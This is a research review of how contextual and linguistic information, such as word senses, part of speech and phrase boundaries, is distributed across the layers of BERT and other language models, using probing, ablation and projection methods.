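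A layer that separates two senses less strongly may still encode the difference between them. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, found that in generative models the vectors for two senses move closer together again in late layers, but the remaining differences still determine the output. Based on that result, *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) warns against relying on late-layer cosines to separate senses. The same caution seems sensible for masked models, given how much the choice of measure affects the results for layer 11 of BERT-base.

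For word senses, Li and Lu's conjecture holds up fairly well as a claim about how much information BERT-base's layers contain. Layer 10, where their parser works best, scores 82.8 in Zhao and colleagues' test, only 0.3 points below the maximum and 6.2 above layer 5. But context has most of its effect on word senses well before layer 10, and in RoBERTa-large and most ALBERT models the best layer for choosing a sense is near the middle of the network. RoBERTa-large fits the conjecture least well, because Li and Lu's parser works best at layer 21, six layers above the peak for word senses.

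## Training objectives and other models

Scores for contextual properties tend to rise with depth, steeply at first, and then often dip at the last layer. The network's design accounts for much of the rise. The dip probably has more to do with the training objective, the task the network learns to perform, so comparisons with models trained on other objectives can help explain it.

### Why context builds up

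Kobayashi and colleagues found that, on average, about 19% of what leaves the attention half of a BERT-base layer comes from other tokens. Suppose that every layer kept 81% of a word's own content and replaced the rest with context. The share of the original content after layer ℓ would be

0.81^ℓ

which is 53% after layer 3, 28% after layer 6, 15% after layer 9 and 8% after layer 12. Layers 1 to 3 would add 47 points of context, and layers 10 to 12 only 7.

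This picture is crude because it ignores the feed-forward half of each layer and the fact that a neighbour's vector soon contains some of the word's own content, which attention can bring back. Still, it shows that repeated mixing by itself would produce large early gains and small late ones, much like those that Zhao and colleagues found for semantic classes, but could not produce a dip.

Training also encourages BERT to use context for words that aren't masked. Of the tokens selected for prediction, 10% are replaced with random tokens and 10% are left unchanged. So when the loss is computed at an unmasked token, that token is wrong half the time, and only the context can help determine whether it is. The input doesn't mark which unmasked tokens were selected, so the network has to process all of them this way. By the last layer, it also has to turn the information it has gathered into a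 prediction of a single token.

### One network, three objectives

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, compared objectives while holding the rest constant. They trained a six-layer network with vectors of 512 numbers, using the same text and the same starting parameters each time, for one of three tasks:

- Masked prediction, as in BERT.
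- Next-word prediction from left to right, where a word's last vector has to predict the word after it.
- Translation, where the vectors feed a second network that writes the German or French sentence.

They then estimated how much a word's vector reveals about which token it started from. At each layer, they collected vectors for 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens and sorted them into 10,000 clusters of similar vectors. The measure is the mutual information between the token x and its cluster c:

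I(X; C) = Σ p(x, c) · log₂ [ p(x, c) / (p(x) · p(c)) ], summed over all tokens and clusters

For example, suppose a text contained only "is" and "was", equally often, and each layer's vectors fell into two clusters of equal size:

| Layer | Make-up of the clusters | Information about the token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% "is"; 100% "was" | 1 bit |
| 3 | 80% "is"; 80% "was" | 0.28 bits |
| 6 | 95% "is"; 95% "was" | 0.71 bits |

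With masked prediction, information about the input token fell through the lower layers and then returned in the top two. Voita and colleagues call these stages context encoding and token reconstruction. The information can return because attention can retrieve it from the other words' vectors. With next-word prediction, information about the input token kept falling, and with translation it fell much less.

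In another experiment, Voita and colleagues used only tokens that the training procedure had replaced at random, so that the input differed from the correct output. Information about the input fell with depth, while information about the correct output rose. This shows that the upper layers "reconstruct" a token by predicting it, not by retrieving the input. In unaltered text, the prediction usually matches the input.

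The middle layers may still contain the information that seems lost. A cluster can mix "is" and "was" even when a small, consistent difference separates them, so the measure mostly reflects whatever contributes most to the distances between vectors. This would fit Li and Subramani's finding that a small neural network recovers many lemmas where a linear classifier fails.

Voita and colleagues also checked the result without clusters. They took 1,000 occurrences of each of 100 words, added 9,000 occurrences of similar words to each set, and counted how many of a vector's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word. This count fell and then rose again in the same way. The check has the same limitation because it also depends on distances, but it shows that the clustering method did not produce the pattern.

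The same neighbour method also showed what information the vectors gained. Under masked prediction, the identity of the adjacent words mattered most at layer 2, a relative depth of 0.33, and less in later layers. Grammatical labels for how a word combines with the words around it also mattered less in the higher layers. The general findings held across both language pairs, training sets of 2.5 million to 38 million sentences, and different random initializations.

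### How a peak below the top could arise

These results suggest a possible explanation for the dip at BERT's last layer, although Voita and colleagues tested neither BERT itself nor word senses. The correct output is the same token, "bank", in both "The bank raised its fees" and "The bank eroded last winter", so the last layer can predict it without keeping the two senses far apart.

Suppose a vector for "bank" had one entry for the token and one for the sense:

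| | Financial sense | River sense | Distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 10 | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 2 | 0 |
| Layer 12 | (3, 0.5) | (3, −0.5) | 1 | 0.95 |

The senses are much closer together at layer 12, although the sign of the second entry still identifies them perfectly. If this happens in BERT, methods that compare distances should lose more performance at the last layer than trained classifiers do. The evidence for BERT-base is mixed. As expected, Loureiro and colleagues' nearest-sense method loses 0.8 points at layer 12, and Zhao and colleagues' classifiers lose nothing. But Wang and Zhang's method, which also compares vectors directly, works best at that layer.

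The explanation is less straightforward for Li and Lu's parser. If the upper layers move each visible word's vector back towards its token, the vector should depend less on context, and all distortions should shrink. But shrinking them all by the same proportion wouldn't change the parser's output, so F1 would drop only if distortion shrank proportionally more for distituents than for constituents, for instance from 6 to 3 for distituents and from 3 to 2 for constituents.

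The depths of token reconstruction and the dip don't match well either. Reconstruction occurred in the top third of the six-layer network. In BERT-base, the top third is layers 9 to 12, which includes the layers where Li and Lu's parser works best. For reconstruction to explain the dip, it would have to become substantial only in BERT's last layer or two. Measuring token information and F1 on the same layers of BERT would show whether it does.

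### Predicting the hidden word from every layer

If BERT's upper layers serve to predict masked words, its predictions should keep improving up to the last layer, even where other properties are encoded less strongly. Aoyama and Schneider (2022), in *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction*, tested this without training a classifier. They masked 55,590 tokens of English web reviews one at a time and fed the vector at the masked position from each layer of BERT-base into the model's own output step. They checked whether the top prediction matched the original word or its part of speech.

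Part-of-speech matches rose quickly in the lower layers and levelled off around the middle, while exact matches rose fairly evenly through all the layers. Predictions with the right part of speech but the wrong word were most common around layers 5 and 6. In "they fixed my ___ doors", where the hidden word was "garage", the top predictions at layer 3 included "own", "new" and "personal". By layer 12, "car" and "garage" ranked highest.

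Aoyama and Schneider calculated an expected layer of 3.68 for the part-of-speech curve and 5.22 for the exact-word curve. They read this as support for the view that lower layers encode syntax and that semantics is spread over the network.

An exact match is an odd test of semantics, because a prediction such as "car" before "doors" makes sense but still counts as wrong. The expected layer also varied more between word classes than between the two tests. For exact matches, it was 3.11 for determiners such as "the", 7.53 for nouns and 8.05 for proper nouns. Aoyama and Schneider suggest that the number of plausible candidates matters. Exact matches for most word classes came earlier inside fixed expressions, which leave fewer options, and this supports their suggestion. A late expected layer may therefore just mean that the word was hard to guess.

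Another problem, which they acknowledge, is that BERT's training prepares only the last layer for the output step, so a lower layer might contain the answer in a form that this step can't decode. Applying the output step directly to a lower layer's vectors is known as the logit lens. An alternative, the tuned lens, first applies a learned transformation to the vectors (*What do your logits know?*, 2026).

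*Darkness Visible* (2026) compared the logit lens and the tuned lens in a 12-layer generative model, which predicts each word from the words before it. At the seventh layer, the top prediction was correct 10.8% of the time with the logit lens and 19.0% with the tuned lens. At the last layer, both were correct 39.0% of the time. The expected layer of these accuracy curves is 8.4 for the logit lens and 7.0 for the tuned lens. This difference of 1.4 layers is almost as large as the gap between part of speech and exact word in BERT.

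That means the individual figures are probably too high, but it doesn't make the gap an artefact, because a better readout might move both curves. Early predictions deserve particular caution, because *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that in the early layers of generative models, the logit lens mostly produces less common tokens, while the tuned lens mostly produces very common ones.

### ELECTRA and XLNet

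ELECTRA is a useful test of the token-reconstruction explanation because its main network never has to predict a token's identity. A smaller network fills in the masks, and the main one classifies each token as original or replaced. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021) compared 12-layer versions of ELECTRA, BERT and XLNet, the last of which predicts words in varying orders.

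They measured how well a layer's vectors help to compress a set of labels. With N labels from K classes, a code that treats all classes as equally likely needs N · log₂ K bits. A probe can shorten it. Researchers train the probe on a small part of the data, use its probabilities to encode the next part, retrain it on both, and continue until they have encoded everything. If the total is MDL bits (for "minimum description length"), then

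compression = N · log₂ K / MDL

The simple code takes 2,000 bits for 1,000 labels from four classes. If the probe reduces this to 400 bits, the compression is 5. Unlike plain accuracy, compression is higher for layers from which a probe can learn the label with few examples.

The tests covered dependencies, entities, semantic roles, coreference and relations. In BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA, compression started fairly low, peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the last. Compared with BERT, the information was in earlier layers in XLNet and in deeper layers in ELECTRA. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that recovering a token is a surface task, so contextual information is lost in the last layers, whereas detecting a replaced word requires that information through more of the layers.

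ELECTRA's position fits this hypothesis, but its decline shows that token reconstruction can't explain every dip. A broader explanation is that the last layers adapt to whatever output the model is trained to produce. This would also explain the drop that Conti and colleagues found in a BERT model further trained to classify reviews. It doesn't explain BERT-large's early peak, since BERT-base has the same objective. XLNet's early peak is also hard to interpret, because XLNet differs from BERT in both design and objective.

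*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* found that ELECTRA's best layer for word senses was well below BERT's, the reverse of the order Fayyaz and colleagues found on other tasks. The results could both be right, because the first study compared cosine similarities while Fayyaz and colleagues trained classifiers. It would therefore be too broad to conclude that ELECTRA encodes meaning in deeper layers than BERT.

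Fayyaz and colleagues also identified a problem with the mixing weights in edge probing. XLNet's layer-0 vectors are far shorter than those of its other layers, so a classifier may give layer 0 a large weight just to compensate. BERT's vectors vary much less in length, so the problem mainly affects comparisons between models.

### Dutch and multilingual BERT

*What's so special about BERT's layers?* reports that the most informative layers come earlier in multilingual BERT than in a Dutch BERT, based mainly on mixing weights. In both models the weights peaked within layers 5 to 9, at relative depths of 0.42 to 0.75, and then fell. The paper suggests that they fell because the model has to turn its generalisations back into word pieces, an explanation similar to that of Voita and colleagues. Multilingual BERT may have to start this conversion sooner because of its large vocabulary and many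 languages.

The paper doesn't test that idea, and Li and Lu's parsing results don't fit it well. The layer where their parser worked best was no earlier in multilingual BERT than in BERT-base. If multilingual BERT does start converting sooner, this doesn't seem to hurt its representation of phrases.

The part-of-speech results in *What's so special about BERT's layers?* are also evidence against a general loss of information. For 85% of the test tokens, separate probes on all 13 layers of both models were correct. Among the remaining 1,720 tokens, scores for most kinds of function words, such as pronouns, rose for about six layers and then held steady, while adjectives and adverbs became harder to recognise in the later layers. An average over all words would show a mild decline without showing that it comes from certain word classes.

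### Newer encoders

Most of these models date from 2018 to 2020. *Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) compares 25 models, including newer ones. Twelve of them, including BERT, RoBERTa and ModernBERT, are encoders (models that read text in both directions) trained by masked prediction or a related task. For each layer, the researchers trained classifiers on tasks such as recognising sentiment, detecting paraphrases and rating how similar two sentences are in meaning.

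The best layer of the encoders had a median relative depth of 0.73 (about layer 9 in a 12-layer model), with the middle half of results between 0.48 and 0.92. So the broad pattern of a late but not final peak extends to a much wider range of tasks. Batra and colleagues don't give a separate peak for ModernBERT. However, the layers picked by their label-free method outperformed the last layer by an especially large margin in ModernBERT, so its last layer is evidently not the best one for these tasks either.

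Rating similarity of meaning seemed to need deeper layers than classifying sentences. In the models trained by plain masked prediction, at least one layer in the first third came within 0.01 of the best score in 60.4% of classification runs, but in only one of 32 similarity runs. This looks like good evidence that later layers encode richer semantics.

Part of the difference comes from how the sentence vector was built, though. Many classification runs averaged the vectors of all tokens, which favoured early layers. The similarity runs never did, and most runs that used the special first token peaked late. With that token alone, the figures across all models tested with it were 20.6% and 5.9%, a far smaller difference.

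### Masked diffusion models

Masked diffusion models generate text through masked prediction. LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model, is trained to fill in randomly masked text. *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) describes how it generates text by filling in masked tokens over a series of steps. BERT masks a fixed share of tokens during training, whereas LLaDA masks a share that varies at random. *Speed Always Wins* (2025) describes this variation as fundamental to LLaDA's design.

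*A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each layer changes a token's vector, using the cosine similarity between the vectors before and after the layer. In LLaDA, similarity stayed above 0.95 from layer 1 to layer 13 and was lowest in layers 24 to 31. Qwen2.5, a generative model, had no such plateau, and neither did Dream, a diffusion model that started from Qwen2.5's parameters and kept its pattern. A model's initial parameters can therefore matter as much as its later training objective.

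LLaDA's plateau does not establish that contextual meaning arrives late, because small changes between layers can add up. If each of 12 steps had a similarity of 0.95 and turned the vector in an unrelated direction, the similarity between the first and last vectors would be 0.95¹², or 0.54. Goel and colleagues, however, found that LLaDA can do without some of these layers. Skipping six of its 32 layers preserved 94% of its score on school maths problems, while skipping four of Qwen2.5's 28 layers preserved 42% of its score.

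Even so, the amount of change doesn't show what changed. LLaDA's semantic-class scores could make large early gains within its plateau, like those in BERT-base. Running Zhao and colleagues' probes on LLaDA would test more directly whether the BERT pattern carries over.

### Generative models

A generative model uses the vector at "bank" to predict the next word, so the meaning of "bank" is less needed there in the final layers. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them*, tested this on Llama 2, which has 32 layers. Like Wang and Zhang, they used cosine similarity to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. They first standardised the vectors and chose a threshold for each layer.

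When a generative model computes its vector for "bank" in "the bank of the river", it can't use the words that follow. Liu and colleagues therefore also gave Llama 2 each sentence twice and read the word's vector from the second copy, which comes after the full sentence. In another version, they asked the model for the word's meaning and read the vector at the end of the request.

| Model and position | Best layer | Relative depth | Accuracy |
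|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, the word | 22 of 24 | 0.92 | 71.0% |
| Llama 2, the word | 11 of 32 | 0.34 | 63.6% |
| Llama 2, the word in the second copy | 8 of 32 | 0.25 | 68.1% |
| Llama 2, end of the request | 21 of 32 | 0.66 | 72.7% |

The contrast with BERT-large is much too great to be noise, and it matches the steady loss of token information that Voita and colleagues found under next-word prediction. But word meaning in Llama 2 isn't confined to the lower layers. In the last row, where the next word has to express the meaning of "bank", that meaning is easiest to read in the upper half. Similarly, accuracy rose with depth when Liu and colleagues read the vector just before the word in the second copy, where the model is about to predict that word. The best layer therefore depends on what the model has to predict at that position.

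This gives some indirect support to Li and Lu's conjecture for BERT, which predicts each word at the word's own position. It also means results from generative models shouldn't count against the conjecture.

The meaning of whole sentences follows a different curve. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, studied DeepSeek-V3, a generative model with 671 billion parameters. They paired about 2,000 short sentences with paraphrases, such as "We must carefully observe the rules" and "The rules must be followed with care". For each layer, they asked whether sentences that are close neighbours among the originals are also close neighbours among the paraphrases:

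similarity = 1 − (1/N²) · (sum of the neighbours' ranks, in both directions)

For each of the N originals, the measure finds the nearest neighbour, then ranks how close that neighbour's paraphrase is to the original's own paraphrase in the other set. It then repeats this starting from the paraphrases. If the two sets are unrelated, the average rank is about N/2, the ranks from both directions add up to about N², and the similarity is 0. If the nearest neighbours always match, the similarity is close to 1. Because the measure uses only ranks, differences in vector length between layers don't affect it.

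Paraphrase similarity was low in the early layers and highest in the central ones, and it dropped clearly only at the last layer. For sentences with the same grammatical pattern but different meanings, similarity exceeded 0.7 at every layer when Acevedo and colleagues kept the tokens in order. In this model, shared meaning thus emerges later than shared syntax but doesn't replace it. The exact pattern varies between models. In Gemma 3, paraphrase similarity rose earlier and then dipped.

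"Central" here can't be compared directly with BERT-large's 0.92 or Llama 2's 0.25, because the tests differ. The paraphrase test compares whole sentences, using the vectors of their last three tokens, and paraphrases also share some words, whereas the word-meaning tests compare single words that are identical on the surface. Results can also depend on where in a layer the vectors are read. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) found that in Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3, reading a layer's output at 60% depth gave smaller and less consistent gains over the last layer than reading from another point inside the layer at the same depth.

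## Removing information from layers

Word senses are easy to decode from the upper layers of BERT-base, but ablation is needed to test whether BERT relies on such information when it predicts a word. Of the two main ablation experiments on BERT, one removes a property, such as part of speech, from every word's vector, and the other removes the whole vectors of selected tokens.

### Projecting out a property

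Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, start with an ordinary linear classifier that predicts, for example, whether a word is a noun or a verb. The classifier finds a direction w along which nouns and verbs lie on opposite sides. If w has length 1, the position of a vector h along it is h·w, and a projection removes that component:

h′ = h − (h·w) w

Here is an invented example with w = (0.6, 0.8):

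| Word | Vector h | h·w | Vector after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| verdict (noun) | (2, 1) | 2 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| acquit (verb) | (−0.4, −2.2) | −2 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| onion (noun) | (0.4, 2.2) | 2 | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| chop (verb) | (−2, −1) | −2 | (−0.8, 0.6) |

"Verdict" and "acquit" now have the same vector, so no classifier can separate the noun from the verb. The legal words are still distinct from the cooking words because that difference is perpendicular to w.

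One projection is rarely enough to remove a property from a real network, which may store it several times. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the simple example of a vector (y, y), where y is 1 for nouns and −1 for verbs. Setting the first entry to zero leaves (0, y), and a new classifier can read the label from the second entry. In every case Jiang checked in small networks trained on tasks such as counting open brackets, retrained classifiers regained their original accuracy after one direction was removed.

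Elazar and colleagues therefore repeat the process, training a new classifier after each projection until it does no more than one point better than always guessing the most common label. This method, called iterative nullspace projection, can remove a large part of the vector because each round deletes about one direction per label. For the 41 dependency labels, it removed 738 directions from vectors with 768 entries.

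Such a drastic change could harm predictions regardless of what the directions encode. As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions. The table shows how often BERT still predicted the correct word from the last layer's vectors. BERT could see the word in this test, so accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

| Property | Directions removed | Classifier accuracy before removal | Word accuracy without random directions | Word accuracy without the property |
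|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Entity type | 133 | 93.5% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that classifiers can detect but the model does not use, at least at this layer. Classifiers identified them far more accurately than guessing, which would be right 59% of the time, yet removing this information slightly improved word prediction.

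Removing information about the broad part of speech reduced BERT's accuracy much more than removing random directions did, especially on function words. When Elazar and colleagues repeated the test with masked words, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. BERT often replaced function words with content words, such as "and" with "rotate".

The results for dependency labels and detailed parts of speech are much less reliable. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and found that random removal did more damage than targeted removal for both kinds of label. They also tried mean projection, which removes one direction per label. This direction is the difference between the average vector of words with that label and the average vector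 of all other words. In the example above, the difference is (2.4, 3.2), which points the same way as w.

| Property | Nullspace: random | Nullspace: property | Mean projection: random | Mean projection: property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 4.7% | 8.7% | 94.0% | 79.5% |
| Detailed part of speech | 4.9% | 14.6% | 93.9% | 65.4% |
| Broad part of speech | 90.2% | 73.0% | 94.1% | 86.9% |

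With mean projection, removing random directions hardly matters, but removing the property still does. LEACE, a method that provably removes everything a linear classifier could use, gave similar results. So BERT relies on grammatical categories, but less than the original figures suggested. Removing the broad part of speech causes a drop of about 7 points instead of 32.

### Removal at one layer and recovery at later ones

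Elazar and colleagues also removed information about the broad part of speech at one layer and trained new classifiers on all the layers above it. When BERT could see the word, later layers recovered well if the information was removed at one of the first seven layers, with accuracy 6 to 13 points below normal. If it was removed higher up, accuracy was 17 to 46 points below normal.

When the word was masked, removing information at early layers had a more lasting effect. After a removal at layer 2, accuracy at the later layers was only 33% to 42%, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common label. The difference is probably because later layers can still identify a visible word such as "verdict" after the projection and recover the fact that it is a noun, whereas a masked position has no word to identify.

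Recovery is possible because the projection removes only what a linear classifier can find. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports a similar recovery in Pythia-70M, a small generative model. Projecting out a signal that marked memorised text sharply reduced the signal at one layer, but it partly returned two layers later, and the model still reproduced the text.

Elazar and colleagues tested where BERT uses each property by removing it from one layer at a time and measuring how well the model then predicted words at the output, compared with removing random directions. For masked words, the broad part of speech mattered most around layer 3 and again at layer 12, although it was easy to decode only near the top layers. Entity type mattered most at layer 4, the start of a phrase at layers 5 and 7, and the end of a phrase at layer 6.

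This may explain why removing phrase boundaries at the last layer did no harm, since BERT could have already used them by then. It also means that layer 10, where Li and Lu's parser works best, is probably not where BERT's predictions depend most on phrase boundaries. Jiang found a similar gap in Pythia-160M, a 12-layer generative model, where the number of open brackets was easiest to decode at the last layer, but deleting the classifier's direction did the most damage four layers earlier.

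The layer where amnesic removal causes the largest loss depends on whether BERT can see the word. When the word was visible, the largest losses for part of speech and entity type both came at layer 11 (41 and 31 points), and removal at some layers improved prediction. The number of directions removed also varied, so the sizes of the losses are hard to compare.

The removal may also not work equally well at every layer. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) tested six methods on BERT by changing the grammatical number of a sentence's subject. Separately trained classifiers measured whether the information about the subject's number was gone (completeness) and whether the number of another noun was unchanged (selectivity). At the last layer, iterative nullspace projection scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity, where 1 is perfect.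 It was one of the two least reliable methods at nearly all layers, and no method was reliable at every layer.

Canby and colleagues suspect that removal itself causes the problem. An English noun is singular or plural, so a vector that encodes neither matches no real sentence. Changing the property to its opposite avoids this. In the earlier example, subtracting 2(h·w)w instead of (h·w)w turns the vector for "verdict" into the one for "acquit". AlterRep, a method of this kind, scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity at the last layer. Activation patching goes further and inserts values from another input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that this tests whether information is sufficient to produce a behaviour.

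Elazar and colleagues removed six properties, none of which was word sense. Entity type comes closest, because context can determine whether "Apple" is a company. This method has not been used to test whether BERT uses the difference between the two senses of "bank", or at which layer.

### Token vectors that behave like magnets

In a September 2026 study, Liu, Srinivasan and Penn look for important tokens without training a probe. For each token in a text, they measure the angles between its vector and all the others, then use linear regression to predict the others' lengths from those angles. A token is a strong magnet if the regression predicts the lengths well. Its polarity is attracting if vectors that point in a similar direction to its own tend to be longer, and repelling if they tend to be shorter.

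Suppose three vectors have cosine similarities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 to the vector for "the", and their lengths are 6, 9 and 12. The line 14 − 10 · cos fits all three lengths exactly, so "the" is a strong repelling magnet. If the lengths were in the opposite order, "the" would be a strong attracting magnet.

The regression shows only an association, so it doesn't establish that the token changes the other vectors, as the magnet metaphor implies. If many vectors share a direction, which is also a source of anisotropy, several tokens could look like magnets without affecting the rest.

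Repelling magnets in the early layers strongly tended to be function words, such as "the" and "of", in 100 paragraphs on subjects like sport, medicine and politics. This pattern appeared in BERT and in four families of generative models, which received each paragraph twice. It faded in later layers.

To test whether magnets matter, Liu, Srinivasan and Penn set the magnets' vectors to zero in versions of BERT trained further for two tasks. Part-of-speech tagging represented syntax, and classifying film reviews as positive or negative represented semantics. They zeroed repelling magnets at layers 1 to 3 and attracting ones at layers 10 to 12. As a control, they zeroed an equal number of random tokens. The "extra loss" columns show how many more points the models lost when magnets were zeroed than when random tokens were.

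| Layer | Tagging: random | Tagging: magnets | Extra loss | Sentiment: random | Sentiment: magnets | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0% | 6.8% | 67 | 77.9% | 61.1% | 17 |
| 2 | 78.5% | 11.3% | 67 | 83.8% | 80.8% | 3 |
| 3 | 85.8% | 42.7% | 43 | 89.6% | 81.8% | 8 |
| 10 | 94.9% | 94.9% | 0 | 91.7% | 85.1% | 7 |
| 11 | 94.9% | 94.9% | 0 | 91.0% | 76.3% | 15 |
| 12 | 92.9% | 90.2% | 3 | 90.4% | 69.6% | 21 |

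They conclude that early magnets are crucial for syntax and late magnets for semantics. For early magnets, they report that tagging accuracy falls from 91% to below 10% while sentiment is spared. The first half of the table shows a large effect on tagging, though accuracy falls below 10% only at layer 1. Sentiment isn't really spared at that layer, since its accuracy is 61.1%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The extra loss there is also larger than at layers 10 and 11, so by this measure sentiment depends on early magnets as well as late ones.

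Liu, Srinivasan and Penn report accuracies of 91.5% for tagging and 94.9% for sentiment without any removal, but tagging accuracy is 94.9% after the removals at layers 10 and 11. They most likely swapped the two baselines. If so, zeroing either magnets or random tokens at these layers did not change tagging accuracy, which would be surprising if the removal had affected many tokens. The tagging model may have had few strong attracting magnets there. In that case, the lack of damage to tagging would be weak evidence about where BERT processes syntax, because the control matches the number of zeroed tokens only within each task.

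### Whether the deletions separate syntax from semantics

The tagging test can be criticized for deleting the words the model has to tag. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes removing a word's identity, which masking does, from removing what context adds, which requires changing attention. Zeroing a vector removes both from that position, and at layer 1 it probably removes mostly the word's identity.

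Errors on the zeroed tokens can't explain the whole loss. If the model got every zeroed token wrong but tagged the rest as usual, more than nine tenths of the tokens would have to be zeroed for accuracy to fall to 6.8%. But zeroing the same number of random tokens left accuracy at 74.0%, which would hardly be possible if so few tokens remained. Zeroing the early magnets must therefore have caused errors on other tokens too.

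That damage could come from losing grammatical information, since "the" is a good clue that a noun follows. But the magnets can also include special tokens, which the network may depend on for other reasons. Zeroing function words that are not magnets would be a better control than zeroing random tokens. If it did as much harm, the explanation would be that tagging needs function words, regardless of their effect on vector lengths.

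Damage at an early layer also passes through all the later ones. Even in the random control, tagging accuracy rises from 74.0% for removals at layer 1 to 85.8% at layer 3, and sentiment accuracy from 77.9% to 89.6%. A large loss at layer 1 shows that later computation in the network depends on those vectors, but the syntactic processing could happen at layer 2 or layer 8. The middle layers remain untested because BERT has few strong magnets there.

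For sentiment, the late attracting magnets include words such as "stunning" and "exceptional". Deleting these words removes much of the evidence for the correct answer, whether or not their vectors are magnets. Liu, Srinivasan and Penn accept this objection for a third task, finding the answer to a question in a passage. They didn't zero the answer tokens, because the model can't find a missing answer. Instead they tested the association directly, and found that answer tokens were more repelling than the others in layers 9 to 12. The important words repel in one semantic task and attract in another, so polarity has no fixed connection with meaning.

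The sentiment result at layer 12 may have an even simpler cause. Sentiment classifiers built on BERT usually read only the special first token. If this one does, zeroing any other token's output at layer 12 can't change the answer, and the loss there would just reflect how often the first token was a magnet.

Sentiment classification also tests only a narrow part of semantics. A classifier can often predict sentiment from a few positive or negative words, without representing who did what to whom or which sense of "bank" is meant. Fine-tuning adapts the last layers to the task, so sentiment classification could depend on them even if the original BERT had no semantic stage there.

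Penn also co-wrote the 2022 re-analysis, in which Niu and colleagues found the evidence for separate syntactic and semantic layers inconclusive. They argued that the data fitted equally well with surface, syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through all the layers. The new 2026 study presents magnets as a way to reaffirm the contested order while avoiding the criticisms of probing. Its evidence is large losses after an intervention, whereas the 2022 argument concerned differences in probe scores, many of them tiny.

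That is an improvement, but some earlier objections still apply. Niu and colleagues questioned whether the "syntactic" and "semantic" labels fitted ten sentence tests, and the new conclusion depends on just one task of each kind. The tasks also differ in format, because tagging needs an answer for every word and sentiment needs one per sentence. A fairer comparison would train BERT to label each word's part of speech and its sense, then zero the same tokens at every layer for both tasks. If losses for part of speech peaked in early layers and losses for word sense peaked in late ones, that would be much stronger evidence that syntax comes in earlier layers than semantics.
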